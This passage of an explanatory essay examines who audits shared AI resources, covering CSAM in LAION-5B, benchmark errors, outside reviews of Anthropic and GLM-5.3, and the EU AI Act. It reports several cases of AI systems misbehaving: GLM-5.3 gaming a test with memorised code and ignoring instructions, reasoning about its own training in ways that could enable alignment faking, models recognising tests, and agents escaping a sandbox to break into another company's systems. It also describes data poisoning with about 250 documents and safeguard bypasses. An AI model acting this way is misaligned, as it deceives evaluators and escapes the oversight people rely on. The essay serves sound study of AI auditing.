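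From September 2023, Thiel searched the parts of LAION's dataset most likely to contain child sexual abuse images, starting with entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe. This produced 27 matches in one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. He then looked for entries similar to those matches. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, identified 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

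LAION withdrew the dataset the day before, having just learned of the findings from the press. It complained that Stanford should have told it first, as security researchers normally do. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It used them to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It also removed tens of millions of entries that its software rated as likely to be pornographic. People must now apply for access to the new version.

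LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and argues that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. But LAION compared exact fingerprints, which change if anyone resizes a picture, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. Its count therefore doesn't rule out Thiel's "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

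### Who could have looked earlier

LAION was in the best position to check its dataset for abuse images. Thiel thinks it could have removed every known one while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-protection organisation, but LAION relied on its own filters. By the spring of 2023 it had computed an exact fingerprint for each image, to stop people from adding altered pictures to the dataset. After that, it needed only someone else's list of fingerprints of known abuse images to check for matches.

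LAION made this comparison between February and April 2024, and the number of matches depended heavily on which partner supplied the list. Lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, already a LAION partner, produced 18 matches, while the Canadian centre's list produced 1,129. Even 18 matches would have been reason enough to investigate further.

Nobody has published the cost of Thiel's search, but it took less than four months. PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that rate would have taken 37 years, so Thiel had to choose which entries to check. Comparing fingerprints that LAION had already computed would have been much faster, but it would have missed altered copies.

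The law discouraged other people from checking. In the United States it is a crime to search for or view such images, even for research, and Thiel says anyone who came across one would have had to report it. 404 Media describes two researchers at Purdue University who can do this work only because the local police have deputised them. Thiel's team avoided the problem by never opening the pictures. They sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, and the Canadian centre, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches.

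The legal risk is therefore a good explanation for why ordinary users did not follow up their suspicions. OpenSSL users who suspected a flaw could read the code without such a risk. The law is a weaker excuse for LAION and the companies that trained models on its data, because they could have asked the same organisations for help.

Dataset makers may also have preferred not to know. Bryce Westlake, who studies forensic science, told 404 Media that they probably ignore child abuse images in their data because they have no solution and would have to act if they drew attention to the problem. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) adds that technology companies find it cheaper to deal with such material after someone else has identified it. A programmer who finds a flaw in OpenSSL can expect a repair and some credit, but if LAION had found these images, it would have had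 to withdraw its best-known dataset, as it did for eight months after Stanford found them.

However, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote before the Stanford report that people had spent "a lot of time and energy" looking for such images and found none. If she was right, the delay was partly because the images were hard to find. Thiel's first sample also contained no matches, which supports her account.

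LAION now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web use fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations, because filters alone are not reliable enough. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. In the European Union, developers of new general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Outsiders can use a summary to identify datasets to examine, but the developer can write one without having examined them.

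### Why a random sample is not enough

People cannot read a billion documents, but they can read a random sample to estimate how often common problems occur. If 3 percent of a dataset is in the wrong language, a sample of 1,000 documents will usually give an estimate between 2 and 4 percent.

A random sample can easily miss rare documents. LAION removed 2,236 links from a dataset of 5.85 billion, or one in every 2.6 million. A random sample of a million entries would have had a 32 percent chance of including any of them.

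Documents that are rare in a dataset can still do harm. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could implant a hidden fault in a model, and that this number was roughly constant across models of different sizes.

Suppose that 250 harmful documents are hidden among a billion, and an auditor takes a random sample of a million. Each harmful document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

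1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the auditor would need a sample of about 12 million. At one document a minute, that is roughly a hundred years of full-time work for one person, who would also have to recognise the harmful document on reaching it.

A clean sample proves less than one might expect. If the auditor finds nothing harmful in a million documents, there could easily still be up to 3,000 harmful ones in the billion. (With 3,000, a sample of that size would come up empty about 5 percent of the time.)

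Software can scan an entire dataset, as Truffle Security's did, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Fingerprints catch only known images, and a document planted by an attacker may look ordinary. Some problems come from the combination of items. Thiel points out that the early Stable Diffusion models trained on both ordinary pictures of children and legal pornography, and could combine the two. An auditor who checked each picture separately could approve them all and miss that danger, because noticing it requires considering what a model could learn from the dataset as a whole.

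New datasets keep getting larger. LAION's *News & releases* announces an open collection of 13 million hours of video, which would take one person 6,500 working years to watch.

### Benchmarks as shared measuring instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI models, customers to choose one, and regulators to judge risks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation a "shared measurement infrastructure". An error in a popular benchmark affects everyone who relies on its scores.

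Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why builders may do too little to prevent such errors. In their model, a builder invests an amount I in recruiting experts, writing questions and checking them. This determines the benchmark's validity B, which is worth V(B) to society. The builder captures only a fraction α of that value and invests until

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

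where the left side is the builder's gain from a little more investment and the right side is its cost. The best level for society satisfies the same equation without α. Because α is less than one, the builder stops too soon.

For example, suppose that I weeks of expert work make a benchmark worth 20√I in total to its users, and that each week costs 1. An extra week then adds about 10/√I, so the work is worth continuing for 100 weeks. A builder who captures a tenth of the value gains only about 1/√I from an extra week, and so stops after one week.

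This is the reasoning behind Samuelson's condition, with α as the builder's share of the total benefit. The underinvestment follows from assuming that α is below one, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure α for any real benchmark. They have data on more than 1,000 professionals who do training and evaluation work for AI companies. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That suggests people who can write good questions are scarce, but it doesn't show how much of a benchmark's value its builder captures.

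Esposito and Zhang's model also accounts for benchmark questions losing value over time, a problem libcurl does not have. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it loses value if it leaks into their training data. Builders therefore have less reason to spend months perfecting questions that may soon be too easy. Publishing the questions would let outsiders find mistakes but would also make leaks more likely. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret while they are in use and publishing the procedures for writing and checking them. Only the few people allowed to see the questions could then check them.

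Recent audits suggest that builders leave many errors in benchmarks. Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). OpenAI hired 93 programmers to examine 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, checked chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against published research.

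| Benchmark | Released | Audited | Delay | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | June 2024 | 3 years 9 months | Errors in an estimated 6.5% of questions, and in 57% of the virology questions checked |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months | 68% of the tasks examined were unclear, unfairly scored or otherwise unsuitable |
| HLE | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months | Published research contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers |

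These rates are not directly comparable, because the auditors used different standards. HLE's builders later reviewed a similar set of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The delays are measured up to the audits in the table, but people had pointed out individual mistakes in MMLU before its audit.

The high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) may come partly from how its builders chose questions. They offered prizes and accepted only questions that leading AI models had been marked wrong on. This filter let in easy questions with a wrong answer in the key as well as difficult ones.

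The long delay in auditing MMLU does not necessarily mean that everyone was free riding, because an audit became much more valuable as models improved. GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020, and faults in 6.5 percent of the questions hardly mattered when models were failing more than half. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86 percent, and the faults could account for nearly half of its failures.

Auditors can miss errors in benchmarks, as they can in code. OpenAI kept 500 SWE-bench tasks as a verified set after programmers had screened each one, and other developers then used the set widely. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of these tasks that its models often failed and found serious faults in at least 59 percent of them, or at least 16 percent of the whole set.

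### Why some people do audit datasets

Academics and companies audit datasets more often than a simple free-rider model would predict. Baack cites two 2021 studies, one of hate speech and pornography in Common Crawl and one of what Google's filter had kept and removed. Google's developers also examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. According to the Stanford report, as 404 Media quotes it, they found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google never released the image model it had trained on that dataset.

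Academic auditors can earn publications and a reputation, and OpenAI needed a reliable test of its own models. They get these private benefits whether or not other users contribute. But the benefits are greater when an audit finds something. The people Mitchell mentioned, who searched for abuse images and found none, got little recognition, and other users had no published account of which parts of LAION-5B they had searched.

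Outside auditors can also examine only data they can see. Thiel said his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its dataset, and he suspects other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. LAION's openness exposed it to a scandal that a company with a secret dataset could avoid, which gives developers a reason to keep their training data private. A company with private data would get most of the benefit of auditing it, so free riding should be less of an obstacle, but outsiders would have to take the company's word that it had done the audit.

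## Who examines shared base models and the software that runs them

A base model is a large trained AI model that other people adapt or build products on. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026.

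Both kinds end up in other companies' products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model developers and used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, finding about 9,700 organisations. That figure includes investors, competitors and regulators and leaves out private deals, so it is not a count of companies that rely on base models.

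### What examining a whole model would mean

An auditor with enough time could read all of OpenSSL's code and work out what each line does. The auditor couldn't do the same with a model's parameters, because nobody wrote them by hand and a single parameter usually has no meaning of its own. Researchers can link some patterns of activity inside a model to recognisable concepts, but they can't predict everything it will do by studying its parameters. So examiners mostly give the model tasks and judge its answers.

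Suppose a model handles 10,000 test requests without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if customers sent it a million similar requests a day, about 300 would fail. This calculation assumes that customers' requests resemble the tests, but customers keep finding new uses.

A good score can be misleading too. The security company Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice a change without understanding why it is dangerous. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did.

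Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that even good tests of a model are too narrow. They want auditors of the most capable models to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and the way it makes decisions, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. They propose four levels of assurance:

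| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More again, taking fewer of the company's claims for granted | No |
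| 4 | That the company is not deceiving them in any way that matters | No |

Even people who favour such audits don't think anyone can yet do the most complete kind. They also warn that an audit's correct conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

### Whether other resources can replace access

Auditors usually want to see inside a model, and developers usually resist for fear of losing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for less access with more data or compute. They varied how far an auditor could see into a model (ℓ), how many questions the auditor could ask (n), and the size of the neural network the auditor used to analyse the results (p). For each combination, they recorded the best performance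 achieved, P(ℓ, n, p).

An auditor can replace access with questions if

P(ℓ₁, n₁, p) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p), where ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ and n₁ > n₂.

Suppose an auditor who sees only a model's answers needs 3,000 questions to learn as much as one who can also inspect its internals and asks 500. A developer that refuses to give access to the internals could let the auditor ask 2,500 more questions instead. If no number of questions would be enough, the auditor has to insist on access.

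The value of access depended on the task. Questions and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the model's internal activity helped a lot, but deeper access added little. More access did not always help when the detector had not been trained on that kind of lie.

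These results can't be used to price a real audit, because Goyal and colleagues used small models built for the experiment in the first two tasks and measured computing power by the size of the detector, not in dollars. But the result on manipulation is a reason not to let a developer trade away outsiders' access too freely, since outsiders most need to see inside a model when they can't trust its developer.

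### Who has a reason to look

| Party | Main gain from an examination | Main cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Fewer failures, and a better reputation | Delay to a product | Complete |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Reputation, and sales of its own services | Delay, with no payment from many users | Complete before release, but no control over other people's copies |
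| Company that builds on a model | Fewer failures in its own product | Far more than its own share of the benefit, if it examines the base model | The parameters of an open-weight model, otherwise usually just the answers |
| Outside evaluator | Research findings, reputation or customers | Skilled staff and computing power | The parameters of an open-weight model, otherwise whatever the developer allows |
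| Government | Protection of the public | Skilled staff and computing power | Whatever it can secure by law or agreement |

The developer of a popular closed model resembles the large user Olson described, which gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The developer sells the model, uses it internally and has a reputation to protect, so free riding by others does little to discourage it from examining the model.

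Delay may be a bigger cost. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $10 million, and it would lose $100 million a month in profit to a competitor during that time. The total cost would be $210 million. The developer will pay that only if it expects to save at least as much itself. Preventing harm to customers or strangers counts only if that harm would cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

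### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has reviewed parts of them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

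In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

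METR's review examined Anthropic's argument, not the model. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions, but readers can't know how Anthropic would have handled a harsher review.

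METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

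METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. The conclusions are therefore a public good, but much of the evidence is a club good, available only to METR and Anthropic. Outsiders can check the findings in OpenSSL's audit report against the code, but they have to trust METR on the parts of its assessment that rest on evidence they can't see.

Anthropic announced a closer form of inspection on 15 October. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese, reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

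The blogger SE Gyges had already criticised the plan in September, objecting in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The critical reviews of February and October are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. They don't answer Gyges's objection about authority, because METR can't compel Anthropic to act on a finding or to keep admitting METR's staff.

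### What happens after an incident

Developers can restrict outside examination more tightly after an incident. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information.

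California's reporting law for AI developers did not cover the break-in either. The law requires them to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends on donations. It has said in the past that it accepts free use of models and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations. Its donors therefore pay for something that benefits everyone, as the donors behind OpenSSL's audits did.

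In finance, companies pay their own auditors, and AI developers could do the same. This would avoid free riding, because the developer has enough at stake to pay for the whole audit, but it would give auditors a reason to please the developer. If an auditor expects $1 million of further work from a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, the report would cost the auditor $300,000 on average.

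Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a government-backed body to audit the auditors. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, although the rules they propose would constrain such organisations.

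Only four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Such studies are also of limited use to ordinary customers. A law firm that wants to know how often a model misreads contracts would learn little from an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Four examinations of GLM-5.3

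An open-weight model is a closer parallel to OpenSSL. Z.ai sells subscriptions and access to GLM-5.3, but companies that run their own copies don't have to pay it. Z.ai also can't withdraw those copies or make their owners install a safer version. It still has a reputation to protect, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed publishing the parameters because of cybersecurity risks. The planned delay was about two weeks.

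Z.ai also tested the model. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the company removed some of the benchmarks' automatic checks for cheating, because these had rejected valid answers, and used an AI model to look for cheating instead. This may well have made the scores fairer, but the developer changed how its own model was checked for cheating, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the tests.

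Several outsiders examined GLM-5.3 soon after its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment on 17 September 2026, and Irregular's results were public by the end of October. In between, Anthropic researchers tested the model's safeguards against misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, though others can check it because GLM-5.3's parameters are open.

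CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic all concentrated on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasoned about its own training during standard tests. The model considered that its actions might reinforce certain behaviour and so shape future models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, noticed this while reading records of the tests. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

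In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. They don't claim GLM-5.3 did this. Their best guess is that this way of reasoning grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out how to earn a high score.

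This discovery was accidental, and someone testing only for hacking ability would probably have missed it. Outsiders also can't fully investigate this kind of problem from the published parameters. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators should look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, which requires the developer's cooperation.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Apollo paid for Højmark and Newman's study, but Apollo had something to gain from it, since the company advertises its monitoring tool, Watcher, on the same page. Irregular used its own testing framework, and CAISI has a public mission. Each had its own reason to examine GLM-5.3, much as AISLE did with OpenSSL, and none needed contributions from the companies that use the model.

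Such motives lead evaluators to test models that are new or unusually capable. Irregular said that GLM-5.3's attack results were the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model. An older, weaker model might be used in more products, but testing it would bring an evaluator less attention.

### Companies that adapt a model

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as a bank's past customer letters. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples are harmless.

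One audit of a library covers most of its users because they usually share the same code. The makers of fine-tuned models can share an examination of the base model, but each also has to find out what its own changes did. Those separate checks can cost more in total than the shared examination. Suppose a full examination of a base model costs $2 million and the model has 2,000 fine-tuned versions. Checking each version for $5,000 would cost $10 million.

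The bank has good reason to test its own version of the model, just as it would test a payment system that only it runs, but it can leave the original model to others. It may also assume that somebody has already examined the original. That is partly true, since there have been four examinations of GLM-5.3, but the bank can learn little from them about how the model answers questions on mortgages.

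### Responsibility along the supply chain

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided among these companies. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. A company that adapts the model may know the use better but often has less technical skill. The final user knows the task best but may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only from the combination, so nobody knows about them until the product is in use.

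People in the chain can also disagree about whose job it is to check. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They were each building one module, and they tended to see possible harms as the responsibility of people earlier or later in the chain.

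This is some of the most direct evidence of responsibility getting lost between the makers of shared AI components, but it differs from the bystander effect. Each student in the seizure experiment could have fetched help, and felt less need to when others were listening. An engineer who builds a component for unknown customers may be right that he can't judge the finished product. Telling him that nobody else has checked it would not give him the information he needs to judge it, but a contract requiring customers and suppliers to share test results might.

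Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use "diffusion of responsibility" in yet another sense, to mean that so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to hold anyone answerable for the harm it does. They drew on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, some of whom knew little about the standards meant to apply to them. They also cite an argument that some organisations benefit from unclear responsibility and so don't want to clarify it. If that is right, better communication alone will not make responsibility clear.

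Auditing is only one way of dealing with harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the four responses in its title. Suppose a hospital's AI tool leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary. Recourse would stop the harm, for example by letting staff turn the tool off. Repair would correct the record, reparation would compensate the patient, and prevention would have caught the fault before anyone used the tool. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the options depend on how much power each party has. A hospital that buys from one company owning the whole supply chain knows which company to contact, but may have little bargaining power. If six companies supplied the parts, the hospital may first have to find out which one caused the omission.

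### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties for a base model on its "provider", usually the developer. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document how each model was trained and tested, and give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

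The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from the documentation duties if they publish the parameters and certain technical information. These providers still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of those models must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

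A company that fine-tunes a model usually takes on none of these duties. European Commission guidelines treat it as a provider only if it changes the model substantially, and they suggest a threshold of using more than one-third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring.

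The Act therefore makes providers responsible for examining the largest models, which should reduce diffusion of responsibility. It does not require them to hire outside auditors, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

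### Governments as evaluators

Governments can counter free riding by paying for public goods from taxes, but they can also free ride on each other. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, officials in every other country could read it without having spent anything.

Many governments could not easily do such work themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. They conclude that taking part in a test does not give a country the means to repeat it or choose what to examine next.

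### A flaw copied between AI programs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model also needs an inference library, the software that loads the parameters and produces answers. vLLM is a popular one, used to run GLM-5.3 and many other models. Inference libraries are ordinary code and can have the same kinds of flaws as other software.

In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that Llama Stack, a set of tools from Meta, handled incoming data in a way that could let an attacker run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw that October. Oligo then found the same unsafe pattern in the libraries vLLM and SGLang, and in software from NVIDIA, Microsoft and the start-up Modular. Oligo published these findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

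Programmers had spread the flaw by copying code. According to a note in one SGLang file, the file was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects. The danger depended on whether an attacker could reach the affected connection, which careful operators keep off the public internet.

The flaw was not especially hard to recognise, since the documentation for Python, the language these projects use, has long warned against handling untrusted data this way. People who copied the code may have assumed that a respected project had already checked it, though nobody has asked them. They may also have been in a hurry or expected only trusted machines to use the connection.

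Repairs also spread more slowly when code is copied. When the curl project fixes libcurl, a company that uses the library can install the new version. Meta's repair did not fix the other projects, because each maintained its own code and someone had to find the problem in each one separately. NVIDIA and Modular fixed theirs, and vLLM made a newer design the default. Oligo's report said that Microsoft's research project was still vulnerable and that SGLang's repairs were incomplete.

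### How far the comparison with OpenSSL goes

Inference libraries such as vLLM are the closest parallel to OpenSSL. Many companies use them, anyone can read the code, and changing a few lines can fix a flaw, so companies have the same incentive to free ride on someone else's audit.

Free riding is similar with open-weight models, but repairs are much harder. If evaluators discover that GLM-5.3 behaves badly in some situation, Z.ai would have to train the model further and publish a new version, because nobody can pick out a faulty parameter and correct it. Companies with fine-tuned copies would have to repeat their own training to benefit, and many might prefer to keep the version they know.

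Closed models are more like Windows than OpenSSL, because each belongs to one rich company that is plainly responsible for it. The company can fix the model for all its customers at once by replacing it on its servers, which OpenSSL's developers could never do. But customers can't examine the model themselves, and they may not know what the company has tested or decided to leave alone.

It is also unknown how many products depend on each base model and how often a problem in the base model survives fine-tuning. Without those figures, nobody can say how much examining a particular model would benefit its users, or whether evaluators are choosing the models where a flaw would do the most harm.
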